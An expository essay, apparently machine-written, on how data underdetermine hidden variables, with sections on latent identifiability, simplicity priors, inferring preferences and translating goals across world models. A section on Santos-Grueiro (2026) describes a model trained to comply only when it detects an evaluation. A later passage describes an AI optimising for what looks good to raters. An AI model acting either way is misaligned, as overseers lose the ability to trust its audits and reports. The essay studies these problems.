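If the hidden quantities are not Gaussian and the readings are weighted sums of them, a rotation does change the readings' distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, can then recover the original quantities, apart from their order and scale. But if the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity returns whatever the distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 how to construct independent "causes" for almost any data. For two readings, x₁ and x₂, the first cause is the percentile of x₁, and the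 second is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. These percentiles are independent of each other and reproduce the readings perfectly, whatever process produced the readings.

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied a similar argument to programs meant to find the separate factors behind images, such as shape and colour, without labels. They proved that for any model with independent latent variables, infinitely many others generate the same images but mix every factor into every latent variable.

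### What can be added, and what it leaves open

Researchers have since found many ways to rule out such impostors. Roughly, under favourable conditions, the main ones work as follows:

| Addition | Why it helps | What usually stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Side information, such as a time stamp or a label | The latents' distributions shift with the label in ways that a mixture would not reproduce | The order of the latents, and the scale and direction of each |
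| Changes of environment | A mixture that fits one ward may fail in the next | The same, or a linear mixture if the wards differ too little |
| Interventions on the latents | Changing one cause leaves the workings of the others alone | Order and scale, and any latents that nobody changed |
| Sparsity, meaning that each latent affects only some of the readings | Mixing two latents makes each of them affect more readings | Order and direction, and latents that affect the same readings |

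Identifying the latent variables doesn't determine how they influence one another. Kori and Russo note that observational data are usually compatible with several causal graphs that imply the same statistical independences. A randomised experiment can distinguish between such graphs, but even then it gives only bounds on how many people a treatment harms.

The ambiguities in the last column hardly affect prediction, but they can matter a great deal to anyone who cares about the latents. A program that has isolated pain but has its direction reversed will increase suffering when told to reduce that variable. Scale matters when we add up the pain of several people. Suppose one pain scale is the cube of another, and a nurse can either leave one patient at 2 and another at 0 or bring both to 1.3. The unequal outcome has the lower total on the original scale (2 against 2.6), but the equal outcome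 has the lower total on the cubed scale (about 4.4 against 8). If the data fit both scales, we can't tell from them which choice causes less suffering in total.

### Recovery up to a rotation

The strongest recent results concern LeJEPA, a method that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025 for training networks without labels. The network receives pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists in each pair more similar. It also pushes the distribution of the lists towards a standard Gaussian, because otherwise the network could make every pair match by giving all observations the same list.

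Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in a certain kind of world the numbers on the list are the true latents, up to a rotation. The world has *d* independent Gaussian latents, and each changes from one frame to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames and η is fresh Gaussian noise. If the learned variables have exactly the Gaussian distribution that training aims for, the average squared distance between paired lists is at least 2(1 − ρ)d. It reaches that minimum only when the list equals Qz for some matrix *Q* that rotates or reflects the latents.

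The proof relies on the fact that a nonlinear function of the latents is less predictable between frames than a linear one. If ρ is 0.9, a learned variable that is a linear function of the latents has a correlation of 0.9 between frames. A purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.9³, or about 0.73. A variable whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training that rewards agreement between frames therefore removes the nonlinear parts, so the learned variables can differ from the latents only by a rotation, which doesn't affect that agreement.

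Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse: among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and statistics that stay the same over time, only the Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Their experiments on synthetic data agreed with the theory. With up to 2,048 latents, a linear map from the learned variables accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the true ones. With 4,096 latents, the method failed until they enlarged the training batches.

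They then trained a network on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. Linear recovery reached 95 per cent when the arm's poses followed a Gaussian distribution. When the arm's movements were goal-directed, the true joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the learned variables. A goal-directed arm takes only some of its possible poses, and its movements break several of the theorem's assumptions.

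Klindt and colleagues prove as well that an agent can plan as successfully with the learned variables as with the true ones, provided that its costs are the same after every rotation *R*:

ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a)

Here ℓ is the loss from taking action *a* in state *z*. Such a loss can depend on how far the state is from the origin but not on which latent accounts for that distance. On the ward, high pain in average light and average pain in bright light are equally far from the origin, so they would have to have the same loss. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about pain in particular.

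A user can sometimes avoid the problem by showing the agent a goal instead of naming a variable. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the distance between the present state and the goal, so a robot can move towards a pose in a photograph without anyone knowing what its latents mean. But a photograph can't specify that an operation should be painless, because it would look the same if the patient were paralysed and in agony.

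### Separating latents by what they affect

Undoing the rotation requires evidence of it from somewhere other than the distribution of the latents. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of readings that each latent affects, which it calls the latent's dependency footprint. The paper gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one of the robot's latents mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup may also shift the knife.

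On the ward, pain might affect a patient's pulse and facial expression, while brightness affects her pupils and, because she squints, her expression. That makes four links between latents and readings. After the 45-degree rotation, each latent is a mixture of pain and brightness and affects all three readings, which makes six links. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest links, so it recovers pain and brightness.

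The method works under two conditions in addition to recovery up to a rotation. No two latents may have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another. And the effects of different latents on the same reading must not cancel out, since a cancelled effect would look like a missing link. Zheng and colleagues prove that every learned variable is then one of the true latents or its negative:

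ẑ_i = ±z_π(i)

where π is some reordering of the list. To find pain on the list, and to learn whether a high value means more of it or less, the hospital might need only a few patients whose pain its staff already know. Before the rotation was undone, pain could have been any weighted mixture of the learned variables, and the staff would have needed roughly as many such patients as there are latents.

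In Zheng and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the method recovered the latents almost perfectly for every number of latents they tried, as long as the footprints differed. On rendered images with eight latents, it scored within 0.001 of a comparison method that had access to the right answers. It also helped controllers that act through a few variables at a time. All these tests used simulated or rendered worlds, and nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot.

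When two latent variables affected exactly the same observed variables, the method found the pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. This could easily happen with states that matter morally. If pain and fear both changed the pulse and the face but nothing else the monitor records, a program could learn that a patient has some combination of the two, but not how much of each.

More fundamentally, these theorems don't help with the anaesthetic because they apply only when different hidden states produce different readings. If the learned variables equal Qz, anyone with the readings and the trained network could calculate the exact hidden state, so the readings may scramble the latents but can't lose information about them. In the operating theatre, different hidden states can produce the same charts, so no method of training on charts can tell them apart. The hospital needs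 another measurement, such as the isolated forearm technique.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent's choices can reveal its causal model of the world, including hidden variables, without anyone looking inside the agent. They tell the agent about a change, such as a variable being fixed at some value, and observe its choice. Its regret is the utility it loses by not making the best possible choice. If the regret is zero under every such change and every random mixture of them, the choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities of the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to it. The theorem holds except in finely balanced cases, such as when a hidden variable changes how uncertain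 the outcome is but not its expected value.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take a program in a simulated hospital that chooses between the cheap drug and the dearer one, with the usual costs of 100 for a felt operation and 5 for the better drug. The programmers spoil a fraction α of the cheap doses, so that they are certain to leave the patient in pain, and tell the program what the fraction is. Let *q* be the program's credence that an ordinary dose fails. It should switch to the dearer drug when the expected harm reaches 5:

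100 · (α + (1 − α)q) = 5

If the programmers see it switch at α = 0.02, they can solve for *q* and get about 3 per cent. Richens and Everitt repeat this step for one variable after another. They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables to see how the recovered model's accuracy depends on the agent's regret.

However, the programmers must know the program's utility function. If the program assigns a felt operation a disutility of only 50, the same switch implies that *q* is about 8 per cent. A program that gives pain a low probability and a large disutility can behave just like one that gives it a higher probability and a smaller disutility. The programmers could also set the chance of pain and see when the program gives up something else to avoid it, which would reveal how much it cares, provided that it believed them. But without some such assumption,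 as Levine points out, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what an AI system believes about suffering, since they will often be just as unsure whether it cares.

The theorem also assumes an agent that already chooses well under every change. If pain has no effect on the training data, the agent can't learn from them how to respond correctly when pain changes, and nobody can measure its regret. The switch at 2 per cent would then show only what the program had guessed. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify.

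Richens and Everitt's proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that affect its utility. The example meets this condition because whether a dose will work is settled before the program chooses. Most medical decisions do alter such variables, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those decisions.

### Assumptions that the data can't check

Stronger assumptions can always narrow the set of models, but the data being interpreted often can't show whether those assumptions are true.

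DSReg recovers pain and brightness if those are the true latents. But a world whose true latents were the two mixtures, each affecting the pulse, the face and the pupils, would produce exactly the same readings, and DSReg would wrongly return pain and brightness again. Such a world breaks the rule that footprints must differ, but only someone who already knew the true latents could see that. Klindt and colleagues concede that whether real latents are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone", as is the opposite assumption, on which ordinary ICA depends. They defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that the variables that matter for a task often sum up many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian.

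The best reply is that other evidence can support an assumption. Anatomy might show that light reaches the pupils by a route that pain does not use. An experimenter can even make an assumption true, such as by tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug. So a new experiment is usually more useful than a new assumption, and the forearm test is more convincing evidence about anaesthesia than any theorem about charts.

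But some hidden facts can't be tested by experiment. Nobody can test whether Newton's universe is drifting through absolute space or, in most cases, what would have happened to a patient who died if they had been given the other drug. The forearm test wouldn't help with a feed-forward copy of a brain either, because the copy would squeeze whenever the original did. In such cases the choice between models depends entirely on an assumption, and people who disagree about the hidden fact will usually disagree about the assumption too.

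### When the agent affects the evidence

An agent may also influence the data that others use to judge it. The simulated robot arm did so by accident, because its pursuit of goals produced images from which its joint angles were harder to recover. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers AI systems that can pick up signs of being tested. Suppose one hospital program always records patients' pain, while another records it only when there are signs of an audit. If D stands for the complete record of an audit, then

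P(D | always records pain) = P(D | records pain when audited)

for every possible D. Passing the audit shows only that the program belongs to the class of programs that behave well when audited. Repeating the audit a thousand times would show the same thing.

To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour was less consistent when the prompt only implied this purpose. Because the behaviour resulted from this training, the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that can't distinguish a test from ordinary work, so an unannounced audit could separate the two programs if nothing revealed it as a test. Otherwise, Santos-Grueiro concludes, evaluators need evidence beyond the system's inputs and outputs,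 such as evidence about its internal workings.

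## The view that the simplest adequate model should be believed

When no experiment can separate two models, an agent can still believe the simpler one, as scientists routinely do. *Underdetermination in Science* gives the example of creationists who hold that God made the earth in 4004 BC and planted much older-looking fossils to deceive us. Their story can fit every observation that standard geology fits, yet hardly anyone thinks the observations support both equally. On this view, if F is the more complicated story about the anaesthetic, the hospital should likewise believe N.

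Charts can't make the choice, since quiet operations leave the odds between N and F unchanged. In full, Bayes' theorem for the two models and any data D is

P(F | D) / P(N | D) = [P(F) / P(N)] · [P(D | F) / P(D | N)]

The first factor on the right is the odds on F before seeing the data. The second is 1 for models that predict equally well.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes. No data will change the relative probability of this theory and Einstein's. That probability is irrelevant to a physicist who only wants predictions, but a commenter adds that it matters to an agent who cares about angels, and that such an agent would pay to stop anyone from altering its prior beliefs. Similarly, a hospital with a credence of 6 per cent in F expects the cheap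 drug to do 6 units of harm, 1 more than the more expensive drug costs. Given that credence, it should pay up to 1 unit per operation to avoid a persuasive salesman who would lower its credence to 4 per cent, because it would then switch to the cheap drug.

### Permanent rivals and present ignorance

The philosopher Baumann sets out the sceptic's case against believing scientific theories in three premises. The first is that even the best theories have rivals that make the same predictions, the second is that some of these rivals are equally believable, and the third is that anyone who faces equally believable rivals should withhold belief. Most commentators grant the first premise, because silly rivals are easy to invent, but someone who trusts simplicity denies the second.

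The French physicist Pierre Duhem started the modern debate in 1906. He pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as a theory of how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which. For example, a defender of N can respond to a squeeze in the forearm test by denying that squeezing shows feeling. Duhem added that physicists can't prove a theory by eliminating its rivals, since they can never be sure they have thought of them all. Neither point implies that two theories that predict equally well now will always do so.

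In 1951 W. V. O. Quine compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. He argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of the others, including the laws of logic. In 1975 he formulated the thesis that, roughly, every theory has an incompatible rival that will always fit the same observations and isn't just a rewording. Quine left open whether this is true, and *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (2024) sets out to prove it for as many theories as possible.

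André Kukla constructs such rivals from any theory by supposing that the theory holds while someone is looking and that other laws hold the rest of the time. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin call these rivals parasitic, because they take all their predictions from the original theory, and superfluous, because the added part has no observable consequences. Both objections apply to a model that consists only of the claim that N is right about every chart but the patients suffer, but not to F, which has its own explanation of why patients lie still and don't complain.

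Laudan and Leplin also deny that ties are as permanent as they look. They argue that new instruments and new background assumptions can break a tie, and that evidence can favour one theory without being among its predictions. Suppose chemists find that the cheap drug closely resembles known memory-blocking drugs and no known painkiller. Neither N nor F includes any chemistry, but the finding supports F, because drugs with similar structures often have similar effects. The abstract of *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* objects that Leplin wants to use only background assumptions that fit already confirmed theories. Laudan and Leplin's reply also helps little with a feed-forward copy of a brain, since rival theories of consciousness can agree about all its chemistry.

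Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, worries less about permanent ties between theories than about theories nobody has thought of yet. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, he argues that recipes like Kukla's replace a problem about science with familiar philosophical puzzles. He draws his own evidence from the history of biology, where scientists repeatedly accepted theories of inheritance even though theories adopted later would have fitted the available evidence at least as well. New data eventually break each tie, but Stanford expects new ties to keep appearing. This makes believing the simplest adequate model harder to defend, because there may be a simpler one that nobody has thought of.

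Bas van Fraassen would decline to choose. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that its claims about observable things are true. Unlike the verificationists, he still takes the rest of the theory literally, so F is either true or false about the patients' pain. But he regards simplicity as a reason to use a theory, not to think it true. His position applies to both permanent and temporary ties, and it lets the hospital's staff have no opinion about F. They must still buy a drug, though, and if they buy the cheap one they act as if the probability of F were below 5 per cent.

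### Measuring simplicity in bits

"Simpler" needs a definition before it can settle anything. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. Write each hypothesis as a computer program, and imagine feeding a computer a random string of coin flips as its program. The chance of hitting on a particular program of length ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a string of observations *x* is then the sum over the programs that print it:

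λ_U(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here *U* is the computer, and the sum includes every program *p* that makes *U* print a string beginning with *x*, except those that only add unneeded bits to a shorter one.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python. A program that switches to ones after ten zeros also needs a counter, so it is longer and gets less weight. An agent that uses these weights therefore expects another zero. Solomonoff also proved that such an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computer could calculate them, a result that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls crucial.

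Strictly, the formula gives probabilities to observations, and programs for N and for F both contribute to the sum. To compare the two models, we have to take a further step and treat each program as a claim about what exists. If we count only the shortest program for each, the odds are

P(F) / P(N) = 2^(−(ℓ(F) − ℓ(N)))

In the anaesthetic example, N needs one rule about the cheap drug, that it blocks pain. Stillness and silence follow from that rule. F needs two rules, that the drug stops movement and that it erases memory. If the extra rule takes ten bits, the odds on F are 1 to 1,024, the expected harm of the cheap drug is about 0.1 units, and the hospital should buy it.

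Now suppose the programmer uses a language written for anaesthetists, in which the command for "paralyse and erase memory" is as short as the command for "block pain". The ten-bit difference disappears, so the odds are even and the expected harm is 50 units. The hospital should now buy the more expensive drug, even though the patients' behaviour hasn't changed.

| Extra bits for F | Odds on F | Credence in F | Expected harm of the cheap drug | Better buy |
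|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1 | Cheap drug |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% | 3.0 | Cheap drug |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 5.9 | Dearer drug |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 | Dearer drug |

The decision changes between four bits and five. A single letter of ordinary computer text takes eight.

### Which language?

Neth connects the problem to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about the next one. The first seems simpler only because "green" is a basic word in English. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the string that switches from zeros to ones has the shorter program.

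Solomonoff's supporters have a good answer for predictions, but it fails when models make the same predictions and only simplicity can decide between them. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors come to agree about future observations as the data accumulate, because a bad choice of language loses its influence once enough emeralds turn out green. N and F already predict the same observations, so more data can't change the odds between them, which stay where the first choice of language put them.

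Simplicity isn't a safe guide even for predictions. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations to it don't always converge. Its supporters therefore have to choose between a prior they can't use and approximations that may keep disagreeing with each other.

An agent might try to avoid favouring any language by averaging over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that averages over all universal machines yield the same class of priors as single machines. The agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each language, and any set of weights amounts to choosing one of the original priors.

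One could insist on a language that people already used for other purposes, so that nobody can rig it for the question at hand. This is sensible, and it works for the angel theory. A program for that theory has to contain general relativity and then add the angels, so it is unlikely to be the shorter one in any ordinary language. But rewriting a program in another ordinary language can easily change its length by hundreds of bits. The hospital can't use a rule that is reliable only for large differences to determine whether F takes four bits or five.

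### What people want and where they go wrong

The appeal to simplicity has a different problem when the hidden fact is what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win it. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations predict that she calls, but they differ on which result would please her.

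Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function *R* scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's mistakes and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if

p(R) = π

An observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation (the person's policy, π) can't learn more by watching. Without limits on the planner, every reward function fits π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

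One would hope that simplicity excludes such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three absurd accounts of Alice:

- She wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her actual action always scores 1 and every other action 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does. Her actual action scores −1 and the others 0, and the planner picks the lowest score.

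Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

for every fitting pair. Anyone who has the behaviour can build each absurd pair from it with a short recipe, so

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

So each absurd pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. These constants are small in any language that can express the recipes briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

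A further result concerns sensible accounts. For any planner *p*, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The most reasonable account of what Alice wants and how she errs is about as simple as one on which she wants the opposite of everything and errs in the opposite way. A machine that adopted the second account and tried to help her would make her life as bad as it could.

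Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because it must contain a great deal of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the true pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument is open to challenge here because Alice's behaviour is complex too. If it really results from her wants and her way of planning, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. The proof doesn't exclude this. But a slightly longer program is only somewhat less probable. If reversing the signs takes three bits, there is still one chance in nine that Alice wants the opposite of everything, and few people would let a machine act for them at that risk.

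The argument may also seem to count against using simplicity in physics. A physicist could "explain" the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists every later event, or with a beginning that contains the whole list and a law that does nothing. Physicists don't give up on simplicity for that reason. But they can predict what will happen without knowing where a program's laws end and its starting conditions begin, while anyone who wants to help Alice has to distinguish her wants from her mistakes.

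Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's motives must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Later research makes such assumptions explicit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers learning people's biases from tasks in which their goals are known, then using those biases to infer their goals in other tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reverse, in which assuming a person's goal lets us infer their beliefs. For example, if we assume that a server wants only to win the game, we can use the server's choices to infer what they believe will happen next.

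Good assumptions can help a great deal in inferring people's goals from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour does, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. An observer with the wrong model could do worse than one who made no inference at all. Even with the right model, behaviour may not reveal enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents who, like many people, discount future rewards in a way that can make their preferences change over time. They found that such an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its rewards to determine what it would be best for the agent to do.

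The reversal also works on feelings. In one model, animals dislike burns and avoid what they dislike, while in another they enjoy burns and avoid what they enjoy. Both models predict the same flinching, and neither is noticeably longer. We know from our own case that burns hurt, and a defender of simplicity can add that one rule for everybody is shorter than one rule for me and the opposite rule for everyone else. This argument is convincing for other people but less convincing for an insect or a machine, because we would first have to know whether the rule covers it.

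### Does the simpler model tend to be true?

The usual defence of preferring simpler models is that doing so has worked well in the past. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) responds to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible set of data. It argues that the real world is full of structure, and that every scientist relies on a bias towards simplicity, whether or not they admit it.

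But scientists usually use simplicity to choose between theories that have made the same predictions so far and may differ later, and later observations can show whether they chose well. Simplicity's whole track record comes from choices of this kind. N and F will never make different predictions, at least for a hospital that only ever sees charts. Nobody has a list of past cases in which the simpler of two such models turned out to be true about someone's pain, because compiling it would require evidence that distinguished the models.

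Learning theory gives a more precise reason to favour short hypotheses, and it has the same limit. There are at most 2^k hypotheses that take exactly *k* bits. Suppose some of them are bad, in the sense that they wrongly predict more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that any bad one fits *n* independent cases perfectly is at most

2^k · (1 − ε)^n

With ten bits, an error rate of 5 per cent and 200 cases, this is under 4 per cent. Short hypotheses are safer because there are so few of them that a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. Any other list of 1,024 hypotheses written down before anyone saw the data would carry the same guarantee, however complicated the hypotheses were. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend learning methods of this kind against the charge that equally efficient ones could favour the most complex hypotheses, but they describe the methods as a pragmatic base for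 practical algorithms. An "error" here is a wrong prediction, so N and F have the same error rate because they make the same predictions.

It is also unclear which model of a mind is simplest. *Underdetermination in Science* describes an experiment in which a hungry chimpanzee stands between two trainers, one facing it and one turned away. The chimpanzee begs from the trainer who is facing it. It may understand that the trainer has to see it, or it may only have learned that trainers who face it are more likely to provide food. The second explanation is simpler if we count mental states, but the first may be simpler if we count rules, since it uses the same rules for chimpanzees and people.

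The same choice arises with pain. The simplest model could be the one with the fewest sufferers or the one with the fewest exceptions. An agent that always minimises the number of sufferers will sometimes overlook real pain but never imagine pain that isn't there.

### Whether moral stakes should count

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

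Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave other people to weigh the consequences. The hospital's calculation uses probabilities this way, and it shows the problem with believing the simplest model outright. If F needs ten more bits than N, it has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being true, which a hospital that simply believed N would ignore. If a felt operation were as bad as spending 10,000 units, the expected harm would be about 9.8 units, enough to justify the more expensive drug. The view is more defensible if it tells agents to give simpler models more credence without treating them as certain.

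Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that to report a probability, a scientist must first accept that it is the right one. In 2000 Heather Douglas supported the point with a case from toxicology. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide harmless risks missing a cancer, while calling it cancerous risks a false alarm, and pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability. An anaesthetist deciding whether a weak squeeze counts as a response is in the same position. Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence, because wanting a hypothesis to be true doesn't make it more likely.

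This advice is hard to follow when only charts are available, because a hospital that demands more evidence before it accepts N will wait for ever. The moral stakes could still influence the choice of coding language, which the evidence doesn't determine. For example, a hospital might adopt the anaesthetists' language because ignoring agony would be so terrible.

But the hospital would then count the same harm twice. Suppose its credence in F was 1 per cent, so that the cheap drug's expected harm was 1 unit. If it raises its credence to 10 per cent because the pain would be so bad, and then multiplies by how bad the pain would be, it calculates an expected harm of 10 units and spends 5 to avoid an expected harm of 1. A hospital that thinks a felt operation is worse than 100 units should raise its estimate of the harm and leave its credence alone. It still needs a way to set that credence,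 which ranges from 0.1 to 50 per cent between the two languages in the example, and simplicity gives no reason to pick one figure in that range over another.

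## The view that values can be carried from one model to another

Suppose the hospital buys a program whose world model contains only nerve cells and electrical currents. This model predicts more than N and F do, but it has no variable for pain, which is what the staff care about. The staff could make the program use their own model and accept worse predictions. Supporters of translation think the staff can do better by keeping their existing utility function, letting the program use whichever model predicts best, and working out what in that model corresponds to pain.

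### When a goal loses its terms

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its old utility function isn't defined for any state in the new model, so the agent can't plan until its goal is translated into the new model's terms.

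De Blanc works out a translation for models with a finite number of hidden states. As in Levine's world models, one table, T^x, gives the probability of each move between hidden states after action *x*, and another, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's tables are T₀^x and A₀, and the new model's are T₁^x and A₁.

The translation φ turns each state *s* of the new model into a probability distribution over the states *r* of the old one. The agent then scores *s* by averaging the old utilities:

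U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on what anyone calls their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one. To find such a φ, de Blanc adds a map ψ from the old model to the new one and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. For example, the agent should be able to take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also nearly agree about sensor readings. The best pair minimises

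Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two tables contain the same probabilities, and it grows as the second table becomes a worse approximation to the first.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

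A simple program searched for the best maps by making small improvements from random starting points. The best result of ten runs was the following φ, shown with the utilities that it implies:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
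| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new right end corresponds to the old one, so the agent should still walk to the right-hand wall, as most people would say. De Blanc allows that one might conceivably want the agent to stop a step short of the wall because the corridor is longer than it expected.

The goal makes this an easy test, since the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand in the second cell of the old corridor. The same φ would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. The value for the middle cell may be reasonable, but nothing in the agent's old goal implies it. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true of the ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor is recovered only 28 per cent of the time.

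De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents that get new sensors. The search also found several local optima, so an agent's goal might depend on which one the search stops at.

### Agony translated as peace

The anaesthetic example raises a more serious problem. Suppose we write N and F in de Blanc's form, with one hidden state for a patient on the cheap drug. For every action the hospital can take, the two models have the same transitions between states and produce the same charts. Their structure is therefore identical, so matching their states one to one reduces the quantity above to zero, its lowest possible value. This matching pairs the cheap-drug state in F with the cheap-drug state in N.

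A hospital that started with N gave this state a utility of 0. If it became convinced of F, the translation would keep the utility at 0, and the hospital would go on buying the cheap drug while believing its patients were in agony. A hospital that moved from F to N would go on paying extra to prevent pain it no longer believed in.

This happens because de Blanc's method ignores the names of states, so it treats "pain" in F as another name for "no pain" in N. The staff understand the word "pain" in both models, so they don't need to translate between them. They do need a translation for the program that models only nerve cells. But a patient on the cheap drug gets a utility of 0 if they map the program's states into N and −100 if they map them into F, so they still have to decide how likely F is.

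### What a person's concepts point to

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks the same question about two minds rather than one mind that changes its model. An AI wants to help a person who cares about latent variables in her model of the world, but the AI has a better model. Which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the ones she cares about?

The AI shouldn't just aim for outcomes that look good to the person. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They mark a world down when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the AI learns that they prefer mass killings that stay out of the news. In another example, you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque at the last minute, you will never find out, but you still wanted it to be there.

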